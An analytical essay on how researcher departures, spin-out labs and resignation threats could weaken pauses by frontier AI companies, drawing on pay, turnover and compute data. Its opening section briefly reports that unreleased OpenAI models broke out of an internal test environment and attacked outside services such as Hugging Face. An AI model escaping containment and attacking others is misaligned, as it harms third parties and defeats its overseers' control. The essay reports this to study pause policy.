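# Staff departures and spin-out labs as a limit on AI company pauses

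## How AI companies pause and how their researchers move

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Frontier labs include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Researchers try out ideas in small experiments, and the company then commits a great deal of compute (the computing power that trains, tests and runs models) to one long training run. Staff test and correct the resulting model, and the company sells access to it or keeps it in-house. Labs increasingly use their models in-house for research. The models write code for experiments, and the labs want them to choose the experiments too. This is called automated AI research, and in the extreme case, known as recursive self-improvement, AI systems build their own successors.

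A pause is a decision by one or more AI companies to stop or slow specific development work for a time. OpenAI and Anthropic each halted parts of their own work in 2026. A pause can cover training runs, automated AI research or only the release of a finished model. Delaying a release doesn't change most researchers' daily work, but halting large training runs takes away work that many of them joined the company to do.

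In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to help build the means to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, considers "pacing" vague and proposes a narrower meaning. Someone would first specify which kinds of automated research carry severe risks and set thresholds. Once a company crossed a threshold, incentives would push it to shift compute and talent out of that work and into either spreading existing AI or making further automation safer. AI could still improve much faster under this scheme than it does now. The scheme assumes that researchers accept their new assignments.

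A company might want to pause because automated research could bring dangers sooner and reduce human oversight, according to IFP. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. Faster progress would leave less time to fix such failures. In October 2026, Anthropic warned in its prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. It is uncertain how close this is. IFP notes that Anthropic's own benchmarks show its recent models on a steeper trend, while the research group Epoch AI saw no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

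Restraint can also hurt a company commercially. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its precautions may make its models improve more slowly than those of less careful rivals. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a refusal to slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

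### How departures could weaken a pause

An incumbent is a frontier lab that is already established when a pause begins. An outside lab is a developer, old or new, that the pause does not bind. An incumbent's managers can cancel a training run, but they cannot order the people who would have run it to stay. Staff could weaken a pause among incumbents by moving to an existing rival, founding a new lab, or merely threatening to leave.

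The most familiar kind of departure is a move to a rival. Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026. Two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026). Such a move damages a pause when the new employer has not joined it. If Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all stopped the same work, both men would have been under the same restrictions at their new companies.

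New labs are harder to guard against, because they don't exist when the companies agree on who will pause. Anthropic was founded by a group that left OpenAI. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Jeff Dean, Google's long-time chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior colleagues to start a company called Discovery Loop. Google will invest in it, according to *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (Axios, 2026). So researchers can start a new lab without having fallen out with their employer, and the employer may even help fund it.

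The threat of resignations can limit a pause even if nobody resigns, because managers who expect a pause to lose them their best people may choose a shorter or narrower one, or none. Axios observes that one major departure can set off others, and Anthropic's prospectus lists failure to retain key staff among the risks to the business. Fortune (2026) attributes a fall of more than 5% in Google's share price on a single Monday to the news about Shazeer and Jumper. Share prices move for many reasons at once, so the fall is weak evidence of what the two men were worth, but it is better evidence of the pressure on whoever has to explain the next resignation. This way of limiting pauses is also the hardest to study, because a pause that managers never proposed leaves no record.

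### How researchers earn their money

Frontier labs pay researchers a salary plus equity (a stake in the company), usually as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is worth the difference between that price and the share's current value. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share. Both normally vest, meaning the employee earns them in instalments by staying at the company. Someone who resigns generally keeps what has vested and gives up the rest.

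Anthropic's prospectus shows how strong a reason to stay stock options can give employees. On 30 June 2026, the company's outstanding options let holders buy shares at an average price of $2.89 and were worth $98.2 billion more than the holders would pay, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Vested options made up $50.1 billion of that sum, and the remaining $48 billion or so depended on conditions that the holders had yet to meet. Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 in November, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. At that price, an average option was worth about $80 before tax.

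The money at stake makes it hard for individual employees to leave. Weinberg calculates in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that an Anthropic employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would on average have about $66 million of stock once it vests. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion between them, according to Compton (2026) in *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*. That averages nearly $44 million each, though early employees hold far more than recent hires. Andrew Benson, who runs the share-tracking platform Hill.com, told CNN that few people had left Anthropic, because they knew how much money they would lose, according to Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari*.

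Shares in a private company are hard to sell, so companies arrange tender offers, in which the company or its investors buy shares from employees at a set price. In 2025, Anthropic let current and former staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million per person, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. Its April 2026 tender offer was far bigger, totaling about $4.66 billion.

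A stock-market listing gives staff more opportunity to sell their shares, usually after a delay called a lock-up. Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* describes a lock-up as an agreement not to sell shares for a fixed period after the listing. Eligible Anthropic staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell a further 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. After that, most of them must schedule sales well in advance. Unlike vesting, which gives employees a reason to stay, a lock-up only delays the sale of shares. Anthropic's also applies to former employees, so a researcher can resign and wait for the money elsewhere.

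Unvested stock gives staff a reason to stay, but cash from vested stock lets them take a year off or start a company. Palazzolo's *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?* raised the question on the day of the listing. It is too early to answer it, because staff could at first sell only a tenth of their holdings. If a pause led investors to mark the shares down, unvested stock would be worth less and give staff less reason to stay.

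Competitors can also hire researchers away by offering more money. In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to hire leading researchers with pay packages reportedly worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to match them, and at least two of his engineers reportedly left for Meta, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Amodei said that other employees "wouldn't even talk to Mark Zuckerberg". Some of the people Meta approached hesitated because of its weak record in generative AI, according to a Wall Street Journal report repeated in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). OpenAI responded to the recruiters with retention bonuses of up to $1.5 million and faster vesting for new hires, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Faster vesting makes a job offer more attractive, but the new hire then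 has less to lose by leaving a year later.

Meta attracted people with money but did not always keep them. By August 2026, several of its prized recruits had left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026).

### How often researchers move

No lab publishes a turnover rate for its researchers, so outsiders estimate it from public profiles. The two widely used estimates measure different things.

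| Company | SignalFire: staff still there two years after joining | Zeki Data, in Nolan: hires for each departure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 (2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 (2025) |
| Meta | 64% | 3 (2025) |

The retention rates come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm that analyses LinkedIn profiles. They cover all employees, including those who do no research, and for Meta they cover the whole company because its AI staff have no separate LinkedIn entry. If departures are spread evenly, 80% retention after two years means that about 11% of staff leave each year, and 67% means about 18%. SignalFire (2026) puts attrition at about 9% among engineers at twelve large technology companies. That figure includes long-serving staff, who tend to stay, while the retention rates cover recent hires, which may explain part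 of the gap.

The bigger problem with these rates is that they are old. The 80% figure covers people who joined Anthropic between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic. The company had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, so more than four fifths of the current workforce joined after that period. Newer articles still repeat the 80% figure, and SignalFire's 2026 report has no update.

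Zeki Data, a British data company, has more recent and more relevant figures. In August 2026 it compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies, excluding managers, interns and non-technical staff. Its ratios compare hires with departures, so fast growth raises them, and a lab that doubles in size will have a high ratio even if many people leave. Nolan also gives Zeki's average growth rates since 2022, which allow a rough correction. If Anthropic's technical staff grew by its average of 152% in 2025, then 22 hires per departure implies about 7 departures for every 100 people on staff at the start of the year. The same calculation for OpenAI, using its average growth of 97%, gives about 21. Both estimates are crude, but they rank the two companies in the same order as SignalFire does.

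DeepMind made about 12 hires for each departure in the second quarter of 2023 and now makes roughly 2. Of those who left in the past twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. A pause that bound all four companies would therefore still have covered 60% of these leavers. The other 40% went elsewhere, and Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that many more people than usual now leave to set up their own companies and take friends along.

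People also move from young labs back to incumbents. Kahn and Goldman (2026) report that in January 2026 three members of the founding team at Thinking Machines Lab, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, left to return to OpenAI. In July Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving, the fourth co-founder to do so within a year, and she too reportedly returned to OpenAI, to work on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic also lost three senior people from its coding product, Claude Code, in two weeks before its listing, and the product lead, Cat Wu, joined OpenAI, according to TMTPost's *Cat Wu入职OpenAI，Anthropic上市前突现核心离职潮*.

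Pay is only one reason researchers change employers. Axios reports that top researchers also say they care about access to compute, influence over what their employer builds, and freedom to follow their own technical approach. A pause could reduce all three at an established company. Some researchers also believe their skills will earn premium pay only until AI systems do more of the research themselves, so waiting even a few months would be expensive for them.

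## The argument that a company pause leaks through its staff

A 2023 post on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk, argued that a company's own staff could keep it from pausing. The post, *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, concerns conditional pauses, in which a company commits in advance to stop if its models become too dangerous. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.)

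The argument starts with capability researchers, who make models more powerful and whose work a pause disrupts most. According to the post, they often have the highest status in the company and have been there longer than most product staff, so they can rally colleagues against a decision they dislike. If they join a lab that is still working, their skills and inside knowledge speed it up, and the pausing company falls behind. Managers who foresee this have a strong reason not to pause, and a company that pauses anyway loses staff to companies that keep working.

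The post also describes how staff departures could harm everyone else. A conditional pause begins when development becomes dangerous, and any lab that reaches that stage might fail to stop. If researchers leave the pausing company for labs that were further behind, more labs reach that stage.

The post's author thought a sudden pause could provoke a backlash as large as the one at OpenAI in November 2023, when staff threatened to leave after the board fired Sam Altman. The author admitted knowing "approximately nothing about internal governance at AGI labs", so the argument rests on reasoning about incentives, with no evidence from inside a company.

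### Whether to stay or leave

An inequality can describe the choice that each researcher faces. The researcher stays if

**W + E + B ≥ O − C**

W is the researcher's pay at the current company, and E is the value of their unvested equity under the pause. B is belief in the cause, measured as the money the researcher would give up to support the pause. B is negative for someone who thinks the pause is a mistake. O is the outside offer, including salary, stock and the appeal of the work, and C is the cost of moving.

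In an invented example, a researcher has $10 million of unvested equity, and a rival offers the same salary plus $9 million of stock. Before any pause, the researcher stays, even if moving is free and they don't believe in the company's cause. Then the company pauses and the equity falls to $6 million. The researcher would now gain $3 million by leaving, and stays only if a bonus from the company, the expense of moving and belief in its cause together make up the difference. Any fall of more than 10% in the equity would have made the rival's offer worth more.

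If the researcher thinks the shares have a three-in-four chance of recovering fully and will otherwise stay where they are, the equity is worth $9 million to them, which matches the rival's offer. A short pause should therefore lead fewer people to leave than an open-ended one. The rival's stock is risky too. If the researcher thinks the rival has an even chance of failing, its $9 million offer is worth only $4.5 million, less than the equity at the old company.

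Sums of this size are realistic at Anthropic, where unvested options worth about $48 billion average around $9 million per employee, though holdings differ widely. Options that let early staff buy shares for a few dollars would lose roughly the same percentage of their value as the shares, while options with a purchase price close to the current share price could lose nearly all their value after a modest fall.

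It is less certain that a pause would cut the share price. A later LessWrong post, *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, proposes that companies warn every new employee that a pause is coming and that "the value of your equity might tank". One commenter there expected the price to fall especially if other companies didn't pause too. A pause would also delay new capabilities, and Reporter.gr's *Η AI καλπάζει τρομακτικά γρήγορα* notes that these help a lab justify its next funding round or a stock-market listing.

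An industry-wide pause might have the opposite effect. David Bellamy, a researcher at the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, argues in NPR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026) that a freeze would let the company with the strongest model dominate the market. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, also thinks a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the leaders' advantage. Both work for competitors of the leading labs, so they have an interest in making this argument. But if they are right, equity in the leading companies could hold or gain value, and their staff would have less reason to leave. The example's fall from $10 million to $6 million is most plausible when one company pauses alone.

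Vested stock doesn't appear in the inequality because employees keep it whether they stay or leave. But a pause that lowers the share price still costs long-serving researchers money on their vested stock. Resigning won't recover that money, but getting managers to end the pause might. Staff with large vested holdings therefore have a financial reason to threaten to resign even if they would rather stay.

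### Who leaves first and who follows

Two researchers with the same stock and the same outside offer can differ in how much they believe in the pause. In the example, if moving costs nothing, everyone whose belief is worth less than $3 million to them leaves. The outside lab then gets the people who worry least about the dangers, and the pausing company keeps the more cautious ones.

Something similar happens among companies. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that the companies that care most about safety are the most likely to obey a pause, so a badly enforced one mainly hurts them. If both effects operate, the least worried researchers end up at the least cautious labs. That could be worse than the same number of random departures, because those researchers would be less likely to object when their new employer took risks.

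Before a pause, though, the most worried people may be the ones who leave. The Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 because he didn't want to take part in a race to build self-improving AI, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. Someone with his views would probably have stayed through a pause. The longer a company keeps racing, the fewer such people it may have left when it stops. One commenter on the endorsement post expects frontier labs to enter a pause with a culture built around making models bigger and staff deeply attached to that work. Coxon is only one case, and there is no public data on how worried the typical leaver is.

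Departures can also cause more departures. When a researcher leaves, the share price may fall, colleagues may lose someone they came to work with, and the new lab may look more likely to succeed. Suppose five researchers all face the $3 million gap, and their reasons to stay (B plus C) are worth $2 million, $3.5 million, $4 million, $4.5 million and $5 million. At first, only the researcher whose reasons are worth $2 million leaves. If each departure widens the gap by $1 million, the gap grows to $4 million and the next researcher leaves. That raises it to $5 million, so two more leave, and then the last one follows. If each departure widens the gap by only $400,000, the gap stops at $3.4 million and four of the five stay.

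A small difference in how much colleagues matter to one another can therefore determine whether a company loses one person or a whole team, and it makes the first person who might leave unusually valuable to the company. In the example's worse case, a $1 million bonus for that researcher would have kept all five.

Researchers sometimes leave in groups, as Jeff Dean and his colleagues did at Google, though their departure did not involve a pause. A cascade would produce group departures, but people who leave together may just have reached the same conclusion at the same time.

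The same effect could help bring about a pause. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a proposal from May 2026, would have researchers promise to stop capability work for a set number of months if enough colleagues at every frontier lab promised the same. Someone who would not stop work alone might do so with a few hundred others. The plan is to survey lab staff before collecting any pledges, so it is not known how many would sign.

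### When a whole country slows down

The argument also applies to countries. If one government makes all its AI companies slow down, researchers can join labs abroad, and a foreign lab might let them work remotely. Bellamy's institute, which he estimates is about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic, is one place they could go, and a US slowdown would give it no reason to stop hiring.

For many researchers in the United States, moving abroad would mean going home. The pledge proposal cites an estimate that about two thirds of the country's top AI researchers studied elsewhere, mostly in China and India. Some hold H-1B work visas and have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lose their jobs. This makes it harder to quit and start a lab in the United States, but it doesn't stop them from taking a job in another country.

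The US government's cuts to science funding are a partial comparison. In early 2025 it began terminating and freezing research grants. Shortly afterwards, Azoulay, Sadun and Scur (2026), in *Before the Exodus?*, surveyed 916 PhD students and postdoctoral researchers in biomedicine. The share who thought they were likely to stay in the country was 21 percentage points lower than six months earlier. So when a country makes research harder, many young scientists at least think about leaving.

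The survey measured intentions, and many of these scientists may never leave. A young scientist whose grant disappears may lose their job, whereas an AI company can keep paying its staff during a pause. AI researchers may also have to give up millions of dollars in unvested stock if they leave, which few PhD students would. The survey is stronger evidence that researchers respond to national policy than it is of how many AI researchers would emigrate.

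### How well the argument holds up

The claim that a pause affects capability researchers most is close to true by definition, at least when the pause covers training runs or automated research. How badly it affects them depends on what other work the company gives them. One commenter on the 2023 post doubted that a large company could move much of its workforce to new work within days or weeks, and could think of few precedents apart from the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Another replied that software companies regularly reorganise and move people between very different teams, sometimes across much of the company at once. This commenter added that most jobs at an AI company wouldn't change much, because people who run servers or clean data can do the same work for a safety project. The relatively small number of researchers would face the biggest change, the commenter thought, but good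 ones probably had ideas for safety projects already.

Reassignment is a good answer to the fear that a pause would leave hundreds of people with nothing to do, but a weaker answer to the fear that the best researchers would leave. It doesn't restore the value of their stock, and rivals most want to hire the people whose jobs change most. It also works only if the company can still afford its staff. Layoffs would send people to outside labs too, and a commenter on the endorsement post suggested that a company might have to dismiss three quarters of its workforce to sustain a pause of several years.

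The argument also assumes that many capability researchers would resent a pause, but some senior ones have publicly asked for a slowdown. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown* that Jakub Pachocki, who leads OpenAI's research, had argued for one. According to Reporter.gr, he thinks the top labs should be willing to coordinate a voluntary slowdown if they need more confidence in their safety measures. His colleague Aidan Clark wondered for the first time whether things were moving too fast. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff who signed the July 2026 letter, wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The post is probably right that high-status researchers can sway their colleagues, but they could also sway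 them in favour of a pause.

But researchers give up much less by signing a letter than by accepting a pause. The letter called for an international effort, Fortune reported. It did not ask the signatories' own employers to stop while others continued. A researcher can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still leave a company that slows down alone. The signatories are also few compared with the combined staff of the frontier labs.

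There is good evidence that researchers move between labs for money, compute and interesting work, but no frontier lab has yet stopped its most advanced work for long enough to test whether a pause makes them leave. Leaving would also achieve little if every lab that could match a researcher's pay joined the pause. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, describes ways for several developers to stop together, including one in which all of them pause if any of their models fails a safety test. The heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company) say they support slowing down, according to NPR, although they disagree about how. NPR doesn't list Mark Zuckerberg, whose company, Meta, made the biggest reported pay offers of 2025. One rich company outside a joint pause could be enough to keep offers high.

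A pause could even improve the offers researchers get from outside the paused labs. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* recounts a 2026 conversation with antra, a contributor to the AI research group Anima Labs, who argued that capability research needs fairly little compute or investment. Antra claimed that outsiders mostly don't attempt it because investors expect the frontier labs to make the advances first. If those labs stopped, investors would have a new reason to fund outsiders, who would then compete for the same researchers. The conversation was casual, and antra gave no figures for the cost of such research. A commenter on the pledge proposal suggested instead that progress may depend more on resources than on researchers, in which case staff who left would matter less unless they had a large supply of compute.

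Scarcity also makes departing staff valuable to rivals. A commenter on the 2023 post estimated that no more than a few thousand people had ever been able to experiment with AI on large computing clusters. A pausing company could keep some of them off the market by paying them to stay, but this would help only until tens of thousands of newcomers had learned the same skills. The commenter added that automated research could eventually let outside labs use compute in place of talent. Both changes would make retaining any particular researcher less important without making the pause more secure.

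The claim that managers will refuse to pause because they fear losing staff is wrong in its strongest form, since OpenAI and Anthropic both halted some work in 2026. Fear of departures may still have made those pauses shorter or narrower, but no public evidence shows that it did. Managers also have reasons to keep going that don't depend on staff loyalty, including the need to raise money and the deep mistrust between Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei that Reporter.gr describes. Managers were also better prepared than the post suggested. One commenter, who appears to work at Anthropic, pointed out that the company's safety policy at the time committed it to planning for a pause, and that staff had discussed what they would do.

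The final step, in which more labs reach the dangerous stage, depends on how much time leavers save their new employers. A lab six months behind might reach the same capability within six months without hiring anyone from a pausing company. If a few leavers cut that to four months, a three-month pause would still end before the lab caught up, but a five-month pause would not.

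## Two arguments that a pause can survive departures

One argument is that departures do little harm to a pause because researchers who leave a frontier lab take their knowledge but not its computers, and they cannot continue frontier work without compute. Another is that, even if people who leave can do useful work elsewhere, the freedom to leave gives staff power over their managers, which they can use to make a company more careful.

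### What frontier work needs besides people

OpenAI is the only frontier lab that has disclosed how its computing capacity grew. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. The 2025 capacity was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch's central estimates for the same date are 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's lab and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

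Those totals include chips that serve customers, which a new lab could do without at first. About half of OpenAI's compute went to research and development in 2025. Most research spending pays for experiments and generating training data. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, only about 10% of it on final training runs. Epoch AI gives a projected figure of about $9 billion for 2025. Two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, spent $141 million and $216 million over roughly a year, with 23% and 12% respectively going to final runs.

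These proportions help leavers in one way, because someone who already knows which experiments worked could in principle skip the others. In OpenAI's case, that would cut a $5 billion bill to about $500 million. Denain and Wu raise this possibility for any competitor that learns from the leaders. But MiniMax and Z.ai, which could also study the leaders' models and published research, still spent most of their research compute on work other than final runs.

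### Whether good ideas work without large computers

Models also improve because researchers find ways to train them with less compute. If those methods worked equally well at every size, a departing researcher could take them to a small lab and get the full benefit. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested whether they do in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). They started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They then removed improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models needed to perform as well. Even after adding other researchers' estimates for methods they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

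Gundlach and colleagues then compared the Transformer with the LSTM, the older design it replaced, across a range of model sizes. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolating the trend to 2023 training budgets gives a gap of 352 times. The switch to the Transformer and a later discovery about how to balance model size against training data account for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale where each doubling counts the same. So the companies with the largest computers gained most from the new methods.

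The figure of 352 is an extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), tiny by 2023 standards. The study also leaves out everything discovered since then. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which fitted statistical models to past results, found this kind of scale effect negligible. The controlled comparison is better evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with size, but nobody has measured how large that advantage is in frontier models.

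It is also less relevant to leavers than it seems, because every lab already has the Transformer. The improvements made since 2017 that Gundlach and colleagues tested seem to work about equally well at every scale, so leavers could use them at a smaller lab, but most save less than half the compute. It is unknown whether the frontier labs' newest secrets are more like these small improvements or more like the Transformer.

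Finding a new method can take much less computing power than exploiting it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogued 36 innovations behind two leading open models and estimated the computing power used to develop each. About half would have been possible on eight H100s. The Transformer itself came out of experiments on eight older chips that were together less than a tenth as fast as one H100. The estimates cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed attempts and later tests at scale. The hardware used to develop a typical innovation has also roughly doubled each year.

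Denain and Wu assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour for a similar chip. At that price, a year's rent would be:

| H100s | Rent for a year | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | $105,000–$210,000 | Enough for about half of Barnett's 36 innovations |
| 1,000 | $13–26 million | A typical innovation in 2028, if Barnett's trend continues |
| 100,000 | $1.3–2.6 billion | All of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2023 |
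| 1.7 million | $22–45 billion | All of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 |

A few former employees with modest savings could therefore look for the next important idea, but they would need a rich backer to turn it into a frontier model.

A very good team could make up for having fewer chips only if researchers can substitute for compute. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily they can, using data on how four labs divided their spending between staff and compute as chips became cheaper relative to salaries. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is near zero if researchers and compute can't replace each other and above one if they replace each other easily. Their basic model gave 2.58, which would mean that careful people can get by with fewer experiments. A second model, in which experiments have to grow along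 with frontier models, gave a figure indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that people without chips are stuck. With only 27 observations and some very rough data, Whitfill and Wu could not say which model is right.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) argues more confidently that an advantage in compute outweighs ideas. It concludes that labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't catch up through better ideas or copied ones. Researchers spread ideas when they change jobs, but they move both to and from the leading labs, and a lab that learns a new method still needs perhaps three months for a training run. Training on a stronger model's outputs helps more and might cut the compute needed severalfold.

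But Epoch's essay is about a race in which the leaders keep advancing. In a pause, an outside lab only has to reach the point where they stopped. Suppose its compute triples in a year, as the world's total did in 2025, and better methods cut the compute it needs by two thirds, the yearly rate that Barnett cites. At those rates, the lab gains a factor of nine each year and closes a tenfold gap in just over a year. Methods would probably improve more slowly with the leaders' research on hold, but a shortage of compute still seems to protect a pause of a few months better than one of several years.

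### Watching chips instead of people

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their hardware from a handful of companies, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google alone owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If these suppliers refused to rent chips for work that a pause forbids, they could stop even a lab founded after the pause began, which an agreement among today's labs can't do. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, thinks the very specific supply chain for chips also gives people who want to restrain AI development significant leverage.

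Chips are also easier to count than departures. Epoch estimates each lab's compute from power disclosures, financial filings and studies of data centres, whereas outsiders have to search public profiles to find out where researchers went. The compute estimates are still rough. DeepMind's ranges from 1 million to 2.5 million H100s because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips between the lab, cloud customers and its other products.

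Knowing what the chips are doing is even harder. The five richest labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Much of the rest ran other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose what people see on Instagram, and its owners could switch some of it to training frontier models without buying anything. A small lab would be nearly impossible to spot, since 1,000 H100s are less than 0.01% of the roughly 16 million then in operation. Monitoring would therefore detect an attempt to build another OpenAI long before it detected a few former employees testing ideas.

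### How leavers could still get compute

Investors have been willing to pay for chips for famous researchers. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and raised more than $1 billion for his company, Safe Superintelligence, according to Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall*. At the prices above, $1 billion would rent between 38,000 and 76,000 H100s for a year if spent on nothing else. That is enough for serious research, but it is less compute than OpenAI had at the end of 2023. The article also suggests that promising start-ups may sell themselves to the giants, which would give their staff access to much more hardware for developing their ideas.

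The companies best placed to refuse compute to staff who leave also make money by supplying it. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all invested in Anthropic, whose founders had left OpenAI. A pause could also make more chips available to new labs. If the pausing labs gave up some of the chips they rent, cloud companies would look for other customers, and rental prices, which rose about 30% in early 2026, might fall. The pausing labs could prevent this by keeping their contracts and using the chips for customers or safety research, but they would still have to pay for them.

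A rival that already has the compute needs only the people. Meta owned about 10% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, more than OpenAI rented. In 2026 xAI, now SpaceXAI, agreed to rent Anthropic an entire data centre, equivalent to about 300,000 H100s, and part of another. Epoch suspects that two Grok models were inefficient for their size. If so, a few people who know how to train models better might help the company more than another data centre would. The compute argument is weak for such a company, so one researcher who joins a rich rival threatens a pause more than several who start a lab from scratch.

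AI systems might also take over the work of scarce researchers. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress could keep accelerating without more people or chips. They calculate that, for that to happen, each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores, would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that the actual effect since coding agents appeared is 9%, and it seems to be growing. While the effect is below 15%, an outside lab still needs more people or chips to keep speeding up. Above that threshold, a lab with enough compute could do without the researchers who left. Control over chips would then matter even more, because the need to run experiments could still hold automated research back.

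### How the freedom to leave can restrain a company

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight from someone who could leave. Loyalty keeps people from leaving at once, which gives their complaints time to work.

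Frontier researchers are scarce, so they are unusually well placed to complain. A researcher who thinks a training run is reckless can argue against it, refuse to work on it or threaten to resign, and managers who fear a wave of departures have a reason to give way. That fear could stop a company from pausing, but it could also push the company to pause if its researchers wanted it to. Companies do respond to their employees, at least in public. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the July 2026 letter about a day after it appeared. The endorsements did not commit either company to stop anything, though.

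Unvested stock makes this kind of pressure expensive for staff. The researcher in the earlier example has $10 million of unvested equity and a rival offer worth $9 million. If moving costs nothing, they will resign over dangerous work only if they value leaving it at more than $1 million. A $5 million retention bonus raises that threshold to $6 million. Bonuses that would hold a team together during a pause therefore also make it more expensive to resign in protest before one.

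### A pledge to stop together

A researcher who stops work alone risks their career and barely slows the company. To address this, *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?* proposes a conditional pledge that binds nobody until enough colleagues at every lab have signed. The proposal has not yet set N, the number of signatures needed from each lab, or K, the minimum length of the stoppage in months. The seven suggested labs are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Signatories could take a holiday or unpaid leave, walk out against company policy, or come to work but do only safety work.

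The idea comes partly from biology, where researchers agreed to stop work towards "mirror life", organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. A website would check each signatory's employer, keep the names secret until the condition was met, and meanwhile publish the number of signatures at each lab without naming the lab. The author thinks governments would learn something even from a pledge that never took effect, because a high count would show that researchers are willing to make a sacrifice, and a low one would weaken the case for letting the industry regulate itself.

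The condition exists because no lab wants to stop first. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking every lab to pause training for six months. None did, and Lawfare's explanation is that no lab could be confident the others would follow.

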